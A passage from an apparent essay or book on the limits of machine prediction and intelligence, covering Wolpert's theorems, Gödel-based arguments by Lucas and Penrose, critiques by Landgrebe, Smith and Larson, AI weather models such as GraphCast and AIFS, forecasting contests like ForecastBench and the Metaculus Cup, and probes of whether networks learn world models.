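An artificial researcher would have to do the same, since the theorem applies to anyone who reasons from fixed axioms. This could be a problem for a machine that, like the proposed Gödel machine, must prove a change useful before making it. It is less of a problem for a machine that tests its successor and keeps it if the successor does better, which is how engineers usually work.

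### Predicting the universe from inside it

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and every force in nature, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Quantum mechanics and chaos are familiar reasons for doubting this. In *Physical limits of inference* (2008), David Wolpert, then at NASA, gives a different reason that would hold even in a clockwork universe. He argues from the fact that a predictor is part of the universe it predicts.

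Suppose a computer has to predict at eleven o'clock whether a lamp will be on at noon. An engineer has wired the lamp to the computer's display so that the lamp will be on if the display shows "off" and off if it shows "on". Whichever answer the computer displays will be wrong. Faster processors, better data, or writing the correct answer into its program won't help.

Wolpert shows that every predictor faces a question like this, even if nobody has wired up a lamp. The laws of physics turn each state the universe could be in at eleven o'clock with the display showing "yes" into some state at noon. If the computer is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside this set of noon states, either answer will be wrong, because the universe will be inside the set if the display shows "yes" and outside it if the display shows "no". The same reasoning applies to instruments that observe the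 present and to records of the past, so no device can be infallible about everything.

This limit applies to every modeller, but each one fails on different predictions. Anyone else who can see the computer's display can easily predict the lamp. Wolpert also proves that for any one question about the universe, some possible device could answer it correctly. So his theorem doesn't imply that people can predict some fact about the world that machines can't.

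Wolpert's second main result is that two predictors can't both predict each other perfectly, provided that neither one's preparations restrict the other's. Suppose Ann and Ben each write "yes" or "no" on a card. If Ann can predict Ben's card perfectly, she can arrange to write the same word as Ben. If Ben can predict Ann's card perfectly, he can arrange to write the opposite word to Ann's. They can't both do this at once, because the two words would have to be both the same and different.

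However, Ann could still predict Ben perfectly. A machine might likewise predict people completely while remaining partly unpredictable to them. Wolpert also defines a more demanding kind of prediction, in which one device can choose any set-up for another and correctly predict its conclusion. Two devices can't do this to each other, so at most one device in a universe could do it to all the others. These results are compatible with Vinge's claim that people will be unable to foresee what machines do, but they don't prove it, because they don't establish which of two predictors is better.

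The theorems are also about guarantees. A computer that can't be right about the rewired lamp may be right about every other lamp in the city, and Wolpert writes that such limits are "often" not relevant to the questions people care about. The theorems also leave room for very large differences between modellers. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), which develops his theory further, measures how much someone must specify about a device's set-up to guarantee correct answers on some subject. Two devices may both be able to answer, but the amount that must be specified can be close to the minimum for one and as large as you like for the other.

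Physics may also limit what can be modelled. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, and quantum theory implies that nobody ever will. An article in The Conversation uses this to argue against a runaway intelligence. Solving problems requires predicting the future, so if the universe is random beyond a certain level of detail, any growing intelligence must eventually reach a point where its predictions can't improve. The article also includes a counterargument that quantum events may only look random because people don't know the hidden variables that determine them. A much greater intelligence might find these variables.

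Experiments since the 1970s have made this reply harder to believe, because they rule out hidden variables that only affect things nearby. In the best-known surviving theory, the physicist David Bohm's, the variables exist but nobody can learn enough about them to predict outcomes better than the usual probabilities allow. Randomness therefore probably does limit intelligence. But the same limit applies to people, and nothing in the argument suggests that human ability is close to it.

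### Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that machines have a limit that people don't. He relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F doesn't prove it. Because F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.

Lucas argued that a machine that produces mathematical truths by following fixed rules is equivalent to some formal system, so there is a sentence G that it can't produce. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so the mathematician is not equivalent to that machine. Because the same argument applies to any other machine, however powerful, Lucas concluded that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind.

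Putnam had already published the main reply in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To do better than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. That is easy for simple systems, but a system that matched a human mathematician would be enormously complicated, and people have been wrong about the consistency of much shorter ones. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system he hoped would be a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it was inconsistent.

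In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose gave a more sophisticated argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Suppose a mathematician is equivalent to F and knows her reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths. She now adds to F the assumption that she is F, and calls the result F′. Given that assumption, she can tell that F′ is sound, so she concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But she reached this conclusion using only her own reasoning and the assumption that she is F, so F′ must be able to prove it too. No sound system can prove its own Gödel sentence, so Penrose concluded that she is not equivalent to F, or to any other system.

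David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from a different premise, that the mathematician knows her own reasoning is sound. He argued that anyone who is certain of their own soundness and can reason about their own beliefs will run into a contradiction, whether or not they are a machine. If so, Penrose's argument gives people a reason to be less certain of their soundness, but no reason to think they aren't machines. This seems right, especially since mathematicians do make mistakes. Turing had pointed out in 1950 that a theorem about machines that never make mistakes doesn't show that fallible people are superior to fallible machines.

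In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed that the same argument could be applied to Lucas, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't consistently say so. His limitation is like that of the computer with the rewired lamp, and it doesn't make him a worse thinker than everyone else.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. He thought that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. Philosophers still discuss this. The Polish journal Studia Semiotyczne devoted much of one issue to it, including an article in which Jeff Buechner sets out to refute Lucas and Penrose, and one in which Arnon Avron calls their theses problematic.

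If Penrose were right, it would matter less to the singularity hypothesis than one might expect. Hutter assumes that a computer could in principle calculate everything in nature, including the human mind, though he adds that his conclusions seldom depend on this. Penrose, by contrast, thinks the brain uses some undiscovered physical process that no computer can simulate. There is little evidence for such a process, but if it exists in brains, engineers might be able to build a device that uses it. A computer that couldn't recognise that one unusual sentence about arithmetic is true could also still be much better than people at predicting epidemics or designing aircraft.

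### Systems without an adequate model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, make a broader argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025). They argue that a machine with human intelligence would have to reproduce what the human brain and nervous system do, which would require a mathematical model of that system accurate enough to run on a computer. But they hold that no complex system, including the brain, has an adequate mathematical model. They conclude that machines will never be able to model societies, economies or languages either, because these are also complex systems.

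The objection goes beyond the difficulty of the equations. Statistical models depend on the past being a fair sample of the future. Six thousand throws of one die give about the same averages as one throw each of six thousand dice, so a gambler who keeps a long enough record can learn the odds. Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems are different because they keep acquiring new kinds of parts and new ways for the parts to affect each other. A record of the British economy up to 1700, however detailed, would have contained no railways. More data from before 1700 wouldn't have helped, because the process that produced the data later changed.

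An old record of the tides remains a good guide because the Moon and the Sun will move in almost the same way a century from now. Nothing so constant drives an economy. In Solomonoff's terms, the program for the tides is short, while the program for an economy may be so long that the error bound is useless over any period people care about.

This argument about societies is strong, but it applies to human forecasters as well as machines. No economist in 1700 predicted the railways. A machine could predict the economy better than people do even with an inadequate model, as long as its model was less inadequate than theirs. Parts of a society are also quite regular. Nearly all the children who will start school in Britain in three years have already been born, and anyone with good records can count them.

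Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people don't rely on mathematical models in everyday life. A good negotiator can deal with a person she has never met, in a situation that has never arisen before, without solving any equations. A computer can only calculate, so it can't deal with a situation that has no adequate mathematical model. This limit would apply only to machines, and the rest of their case depends on that.

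The weak step is inferring that no machine can acquire a skill because nobody can write down a model of it. Samuel couldn't write down a good set of weights for draughts, and nobody has an equation for a chess grandmaster's brain, but programs learned to play draughts better than Samuel and chess better than grandmasters. Their builders needed a procedure for learning and a way to tell success from failure. Chalmers similarly argued in 2010 that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, so producing intelligence doesn't require a theory of how it works.

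Landgrebe and Smith have a reasonable answer to the example of chess, since its rules never change and a program can play it millions of times, while each negotiation happens only once. But a human negotiator also learned her skill from a limited number of past negotiations, and she somehow applies it to new ones. If those examples were enough for her, it is not clear why a machine could never learn from them. The machine may need far more examples than she did, which would be an important practical disadvantage but would not make the task mathematically impossible.

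Conversation is the most awkward case for their position. They argued that machines would not master human language, because each conversation can create a context that no earlier sample covers. The first edition appeared in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models still make mistakes in conversation that no person would, so one can deny that they have mastered it. But they handle many new contexts well enough to be useful, which is hard to explain if past conversations are no guide to new ones.

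### Forming new hypotheses

Erik Larson, a computer scientist, thinks that machines lack the kind of reasoning that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, which starts with a puzzling fact and arrives at a hypothesis that would explain it. Johannes Kepler, for example, noticed that the tides follow the Moon's motion, and guessed that the Moon attracts the sea. Peirce distinguished abduction from deduction and induction. Deduction works out the consequences of a theory, as when an astronomer uses gravitation to show that tides are highest at new and full moon. Induction extends a pattern, as when a harbour office predicts next year's tides from this year's.

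The tide gauge record contains only heights and times, so extending its pattern will never produce the idea of attraction. Abduction is also risky. Galileo knew about the same tides, but he thought Kepler's guess was childish and wrongly attributed the tides to the Earth's motion.

Larson argues in "The End of Science?", the last chapter of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that present AI is purely inductive. Because induction and abduction are provably distinct, he writes, there is "no bridge from the one to the other". He argues that general intelligence requires abduction, which is "currently not programmable", so AI can't gradually grow into general intelligence without a fundamental discovery. He considers such a discovery unknown, not impossible, and worries that companies that make money from large collections of data have stopped looking for it.

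Larson finds support in an unpublished manuscript from the 1950s by Norbert Wiener, who thought it was a fallacy to expect important new ideas from "the fortuitous rearrangement of existing ideas" without a first-rate mind to select among them. Wiener compared this hope to Swift's engine. The comparison is fair for a machine that only rearranges ideas, but Wiener's condition was about selection, and Ashby argued that a machine with a good enough test could do the selecting too.

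One kind of inference can also be done by means of another, even if the two are distinct. Subtraction is different from addition, but computers usually subtract by adding. Solomonoff's predictor shows that induction, done perfectly, would not need a separate step for coming up with hypotheses. Its hypotheses already include a program that calculates the tides from the Moon's attraction. If that program is the shortest that fits the data, the predictor will give it the most weight, even though nobody guessed it.

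No computer can go through all the programs. According to Solomonoff, the best anyone can do is find a set of hypotheses with as much total weight as possible in the time available, and it is impossible to know whether any one of them has the most. This is close to Larson's problem. Kepler didn't test every possible explanation of the tides, and nobody knows how people arrive at a promising one so quickly. But this is a problem of how to search, which a machine may do well or badly, and nobody has proved that people will always do it better.

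Programs that do a limited form of abduction have existed since the 1970s. In 1973 the computer scientist Harry Pople described a way to mechanise abduction, and he later helped build a program that suggested which diseases would explain a patient's symptoms. These programs chose from a list that doctors had written, so they are a poor answer to Larson, who is interested in hypotheses that nobody has listed.

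The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the question either. The step that most resembles Kepler's guess was finding a replacement for the part of Stepanov's method that failed, and Alpöge says that he, not Claude, found it.

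## Forecasting the weather and world events

The atmosphere and world politics are complex systems of the kind that Landgrebe and Smith say have no adequate mathematical model. People and machines forecast them anyway, and anyone can score their forecasts against the same outcomes.

### Calculated and learned forecasts

A physics-based weather forecast starts from a description of the atmosphere at one moment. A computer divides the air into boxes, stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity of each, and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how they will change over the next few minutes. It then starts again from the new values. One small part of the calculation is the effect of wind on temperature:

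change in temperature = −u × (ΔT/Δx) × Δt

Here u is the wind speed, ΔT/Δx is how steeply the temperature rises in the direction the wind is blowing, and Δt is the time. If a wind of 10 metres per second blows from a place 100 km away that is 2°C colder, the temperature falls by 10 × (2/100,000) × 3,600 = 0.72°C in an hour. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so meteorologists add formulas for their average effect on the whole box.

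A weather model's starting description of the atmosphere is partly calculated. Readings from weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so forecasters combine the readings with the model's previous forecast for the same moment. If that forecast was 12°C, a thermometer reads 14°C, and both are equally reliable, the combined estimate is 13°C. Meteorologists call the combined description an analysis.

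A learned model leaves out the equations. A neural network takes the state of the whole atmosphere, x, and produces the state some hours later:

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

The step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours, and for a longer forecast the network takes its own output as the next input. Training compares each output with the weather that followed and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The learned model FourCastNet uses 20 quantities at about a million points, so each state is a list of about 20 million numbers. The years 1979 to 2015 supply about 54,000 such states, one every six hours. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that trained models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical ones.

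### From GraphCast to the AIFS

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was one of the first machine-learning models to compete with the best physical forecasts, those of the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast with ECMWF's high-resolution physical model on the weather of 2020. Over all days, GraphCast was more accurate on temperature at most forecast ranges and on wind at nearly all of them.

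GraphCast made a single forecast and was trained to minimize squared error, which tends to make a model predict an average. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the average shows a weak storm in both places, even though the real storm will take only one path. GenCast, which DeepMind introduced in December 2024, instead turns random noise into one possible next state of the atmosphere. Running it 50 times gives an ensemble of 50 forecasts, about half with the storm north of the city and half with it south. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the tropical cyclones of 2023 and 2024, GenCast's average five-day position error was 335 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physical ensemble.

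ECMWF built its own learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and has run it alongside its physical system, the IFS, since 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found the AIFS better for the vast majority of variables and forecast ranges. On 1 July, ECMWF added a version that makes 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025).

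ECMWF reported in its newsletter that the learned ensemble outperformed the physical one by up to 25%, though it did worse high in the atmosphere. The physical system is also improving, but more slowly. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that an upgrade in November 2024 raised the physical system's scores outside the tropics by several per cent, and that no single upgrade since 2011 had raised its upper-air ensemble scores more.

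These scores depend on what the forecasts are checked against. At short range, the learned ensemble can look worse than the physical one when ECMWF checks both against the physical system's analyses, which contain part of the physical model's own earlier forecast and so share some of its errors. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that this disadvantage disappears when the forecasts are checked against measurements from weather stations and balloons.

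ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026. Version 2 of the AIFS also forecasts ocean waves, and *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) found about 10% less error in its wave heights than in those of the physical wave model. This adds roughly a day of lead time, so a learned wave forecast for five days ahead is about as accurate as a physical one for four.

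### Learning from ERA5

Nearly all these models learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF made by running one version of its physical model through decades of old observations. ECMWF trained the AIFS on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2018 and then on its more recent analyses (*MAUSAM*, 2025). For places and times without instruments, a learned model is trained largely on what the physical model calculated.

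A network trained on ERA5 could forecast better than the physical model used to produce ERA5, because observations keep correcting that model as the record is made. The record for Friday, for example, includes Friday's measurements. A network that learns to get from Monday to Friday in this record can therefore learn to avoid errors that the physical model would make if it ran for four days without correction.

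ERA5's remaining errors are harder to avoid. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that ERA5 comes from a model with a resolution of about 31 km, which is too coarse to capture the centre of a cyclone. ERA5 therefore underestimates cyclone winds, and models trained on it tend to do the same.

The AIFS also needs the physical system every day, because each forecast starts from an IFS analysis. When ECMWF changed the IFS in May 2026, the AIFS's starting data therefore changed too. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that parts of the new AIFS forecasts were worse than before, especially in the Arctic. ECMWF had used prototype data from the new IFS to prepare version 2, which helped it do better than version 1 when both started from the new data. Version 2's ensemble still generally forecast Arctic temperatures better than the new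 IFS did when checked against observations.

### Storms stronger than any in training

A tide table covers only the conditions in its record, unlike Newton's formula, which applies to a Moon at any distance. Sun and colleagues tested whether a learned weather model is limited like the tide table. They removed from FourCastNet's training data every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data, and on data with a random quarter removed but every strong cyclone kept.

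They tested these versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The versions trained on strong cyclones forecast them fairly well, though slightly too weak. The version trained only on weak ones rarely predicted a pressure below 980. When started from a storm stronger than any in its training, it predicted that the storm would weaken. People relying on it would have prepared for a moderate hurricane. Its scores for ordinary weather were as good as those of the other versions, so its average performance did not reveal the weakness, as with KataGo's trouble with rings of stones.

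A physical model can do better here because the same equations hold for weak and strong storms. A short distance above the surface, the wind in a cyclone roughly satisfies

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward push of the air pressure at distance r from the centre, V is the wind speed, and f depends on the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the centre and 20° from the equator, doubling the wind from 35 to 70 metres per second, roughly from Category 1 to Category 5, requires nearly four times the push. This calculation needs no data from Category 5 storms. FourCastNet's forecasts broke the rule within about 200 km of the centre. But the versions trained on strong storms broke it just as badly and still forecast such storms fairly well, so Sun and colleagues doubt that training the model to follow this rule would be enough.

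The model could learn from storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. These versions predicted the missing region's storms much better than the version that had never seen a strong cyclone, and for 3 of 13 Pacific storms they did about as well as with full training. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall in April 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions.

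In April 2026 Zhang and colleagues published a broader test. They looked for temperatures and winds in 2020 that broke the 1979 to 2017 record for that place and calendar month, and found more than 160,000 heat records. ECMWF's physical model forecast these more accurately than GraphCast and two other learned models at almost every forecast range, and the same was true of cold and wind records. The more a heat record exceeded the old one, the more the learned models underestimated it. Looking only at days when a record was broken would favour a model that forecasts records too often, so they also looked at days when each model predicted one, and the physical model still did better.

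All three learned models in that test make single forecasts, which tend to smooth out extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that produce ensembles. For about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, DeepMind's FGN gave a higher probability to the places the storm went than ECMWF's physical ensemble did, but the winds it forecast were still too weak.

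AI models may underestimate cyclone winds mostly because of their training data. Alet and colleagues trained a model called WeatherNext Cyclones on ECMWF's analyses and an expert-curated record of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its five-day position error for the 2023 and 2024 storms was 230 km, over 100 km less than GenCast's. It also forecast wind strength better than a physical model that America's weather agency built specially for hurricanes. However, neither study removed strong storms from the training data, so neither shows that today's models could forecast a storm stronger than any in that data.

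### Chaos

Small errors in the starting state of a forecast grow. Suppose they double every two days and a forecast is useless once its error is 32 times what it was at the start. That takes five doublings, so the forecast lasts ten days. Better instruments that cut the initial error to an eighth would allow three more doublings, so the forecast would last 16 days. Another six days would require cutting the error to an eighth again, to 1/64 of the original.

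The real atmosphere is even harder to forecast, because errors in small, fast motions, such as the air currents in a cloud, grow much more quickly than errors in large ones. Suppose the first halving of the error extends the forecast by two days, the next by one day, the next by half a day, and so on. Then no instrument, however precise, can extend the forecast by more than four days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits both people and machines. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit for weather at about 15 days.

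Hassanzadeh and colleagues made tiny changes to the starting state of weather models and tracked how the forecasts diverged. In physical models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In most learned models, these differences grew slowly, at a rate that didn't depend on their size.

This seems to be because the training data leave out small, fast motions. The learned model Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version did so for only 2.0 days, although its errors grew more like those in physical models. A model trained without the small motions can still learn their average effect on large ones, and it avoids the errors they would add.

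This also helps explain why learned forecasts work. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, while today's models use about 40. The estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the past for a day like today, but a neural network can learn from days that are only partly alike. The real atmosphere has small motions whether or not a model includes them, so a learned model that ignores the butterfly effect would be a bad guide to how far ahead anyone can forecast.

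Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to work out past weather from present weather. Surprisingly, its results were useful up to 6.5 days back, whereas physical equations break down almost at once when run backwards. Such models have evidently learned something other than the full physics, but this doesn't settle whether accurate forecasts amount to understanding.

### Scoring a probability

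A meteorologist can check thousands of forecasts a day. Elections and wars are rarer, and each one differs from the last. Forecasters of such events give probabilities, and the usual way to mark them is the Brier score,

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that an outbreak will spread and another gives 80%. If it spreads, they score 0.16 and 0.04. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.64, so the bolder forecaster pays heavily for being wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

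If the true chance of the event is q, a forecaster's average score is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is smallest when f equals q, so forecasters can expect their best score when they report their honest estimate. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% averages 0.25, the same as someone who says 50%. A forecaster can reduce the second part only by learning something that changes q. Since nobody knows q, a score of 0.1 might be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones, and comparing scores from different sets of questions can be very misleading.

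### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program uses databases to generate the others, such as whether a share price will be higher on a later date.

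In 2024, superforecasters scored 0.096 on average, members of the public 0.121, and the best language model 0.136, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). With access to the crowd's forecast, the best model scored 0.122, about as good as the public.

By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first among the machines. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, asks several language models for forecasts, and uses another model to combine them. The institute found no significant difference between the system's accuracy and the superforecasters'. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. This result makes a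 large superforecaster lead unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate.

The superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions that AI systems answer now. It admits that this estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the result. People also have better tools than in 2024, including AI. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should provide much better evidence.

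Cassi AI's system even ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often involve one-off events and so seem to need more judgement. However, forecasters on these questions are given the market's price, which is already a crowd's forecast. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters listed had scored worse than the price and that none had clearly beaten it, though the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest to doing so. At the usual 5% standard, about 26 of the 527 would appear to beat the price through luck alone, so Dominus was right to apply a stricter one. On these questions, the machine may have matched the best people mainly in not making the crowd's forecast worse.

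Profits from betting would be better evidence of beating the market, but they also need careful interpretation. According to the Hindustan Times, one developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is just under 16 doublings. If a million people went double or nothing 16 times at fair odds, about 15 would win every time. Few people bet like that, so skill probably helped, but a record is weaker evidence of skill when it is picked from a very large group because it is exceptional.

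### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus is a website where people and programs forecast events. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the site's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing and data. It beat programs from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

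Luck plays a large part in a single tournament with hundreds of entrants, but three places in the top five are harder to explain by luck, and Liang's program was also leading a separate competition for AIs. The Cup rewards forecasters who are close to the truth for longest, which suits a program that can reread the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes Preseen's program checking election results in Amharic and looking through Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The same writer compares Cup results to exhibition matches.

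The human entrants may not have been the world's best either. In February Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its community of users by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026*, written before the September Cup, found that the professionals had beaten the bots in every comparison until then. The Cup is therefore good evidence that machines have overtaken most keen amateurs at forecasts a few months ahead, but it provides no evidence about forecasts several years ahead. A forecaster at the company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thought human judgement still had an edge in those longer-range forecasts.

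### Leaked answers

Researchers can easily test a language model on thousands of past events, but its training data may contain the outcomes. If the data include newspapers from December, asking the model to forecast a November election mostly tests its memory. Telling it to answer as if it were still June doesn't reliably help. Even if a model is trained only on data up to June, its search tool can reveal the outcome by returning a page updated in December.

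Metaculus and ForecastBench avoid leaked answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Everyone then has to wait for the outcomes, so the results favour questions with early answers. Weather researchers don't have to wait, because they can test a model on past storms that came after its training data. Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet on data up to 2015 and tested it on storms from 2018 onwards. Weather data from 2015 doesn't reveal what a hurricane did in 2023. Researchers can still leak answers themselves by choosing whichever design does best on the test storms. Alet and colleagues guarded against this by using the storms of 2022 to choose their design before they looked at later ones.

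### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change what people do, whereas it has no effect on a hurricane. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if everyone expects it to survive, and each percentage point in a trusted forecast of failure raises that chance by 0.8 points because customers withdraw their money. A forecast of 5% would make the true chance 9%. The only accurate forecast is 25%, since 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 25, but publishing it would make the bank five times as likely to fail as if everyone had expected it to survive.

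In other cases no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose a strike has a 70% chance of happening, but the government will step in and cut this to 20% if the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 70% makes the chance 20%, and a forecast of 20% leaves it at 70%. The forecaster is in the same position as Wolpert's computer with the rewired lamp. A human forecaster whom everyone trusted would have the same problem, but machines could make it more common by forecasting more things for more people. Toby Shevlane of Mantic said in the Hürriyet Daily News article *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasts were probably already having a small effect on financial markets, because some of his customers trade on them.

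Someone who wants to change an outcome needs to know what would happen if they acted. Asking an AI for a conditional forecast is only a partial solution. Suppose a mayor asks how many houses will be damaged if she orders an evacuation. The correct forecast is a large number, because mayors order evacuations when a bad storm is coming, but cancelling the evacuation wouldn't reduce the damage. To predict the effect of her decision, she needs a model of what causes the damage.

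Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought these systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

### What the machines took from people

Learned weather models faced a harder baseline than models that forecast world events, because ECMWF's physical system draws on satellites, supercomputers and decades of research. They now beat that system on most ordinary weather and on cyclone tracks. On world events, models have roughly matched a group of excellent forecasters on questions that take weeks or months to resolve, though there are doubts about the 2024 baseline.

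The machines did not improve their own methods in either case. Engineers at DeepMind and ECMWF designed the weather networks and chose their training data. Forecasting companies rerun their programs on old questions to see which instructions would have worked better, but the people who run the companies decide what to change.

Machine forecasts of world events are easier to question than machine forecasts of the weather. A language model can give reasons for its forecast, although these may not be the real causes of its answer, while a learned weather model gives only the forecast. Machines can also be cheaper and faster than human forecasters. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

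Language models and learned weather models both depend on people for information, but only the weather models depend on the system they outperform. A language model that forecasts an election relies on journalists and pollsters, as a superforecaster does, but the model and the superforecaster don't need each other. If ECMWF switched off its physical model, its learned model, the AIFS, would have no starting conditions for its forecast the next morning. Alet and colleagues mention attempts to forecast directly from observations, but these had not yet matched the best systems at forecasting cyclones.

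## Two tests of whether a machine has found the rules

A learned weather model can forecast a cyclone well whether or not it has found the physics that drives cyclones. It may have a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings work, or it may only have learned patterns that usually hold. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by training networks on data generated by a known law and checking whether they learned it. They have also tested whether language models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

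### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

In Kepler's model, each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. An astronomer with enough past positions of Mars can fit an ellipse to them and use it to predict future positions very accurately. But nobody could use the ellipse to work out the tides, the path of a cannonball, or what Mars would do if another star passed close by.

Newton's law of gravitation covers all of these. It gives the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r as

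F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

and Newton could derive Kepler's ellipses from it. The ellipse and the law give nearly the same forecasts for Mars, so good forecasts of Mars don't reveal which of them a forecaster has found.

### The orbit experiment

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its squared error 100 steps ahead was roughly a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planets stood still.

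These orbits make a good test because people already know the law behind them. As MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains, if a system does well where people know the truth, they have more reason to trust it where they don't, such as when it predicts the properties of a drug that nobody has made.

Researchers can look inside a network to find out what it has learned. In 2023 Kenneth Li's team examined a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. This was good evidence of a world model. But a network may contain information that it doesn't use when it learns something new, so Vafa and colleagues studied how their network learned.

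When a few examples leave several answers possible, a learner has to guess, and its tendency to prefer some guesses over others is its inductive bias. The *inductive bias probe* measures this tendency in five steps:

1. Choose a world model to test for, and list what counts as the state of the world in it. For a planet under Newton's laws, the state is its position and velocity relative to the star, and the two masses.
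2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its entries, and calculate it for 100 examples.
3. Train a copy of the network a little further on these examples, which researchers call fine-tuning.
4. Ask the copy for the same quantity on orbits that were not among the examples.
5. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities, using a fresh copy each time.

If the network generalises from the state, each copy should give nearly the same answer for two orbits in nearly the same state, whatever the quantity, and should often give different answers for orbits in very different states. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple program that receives the state directly. The network did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

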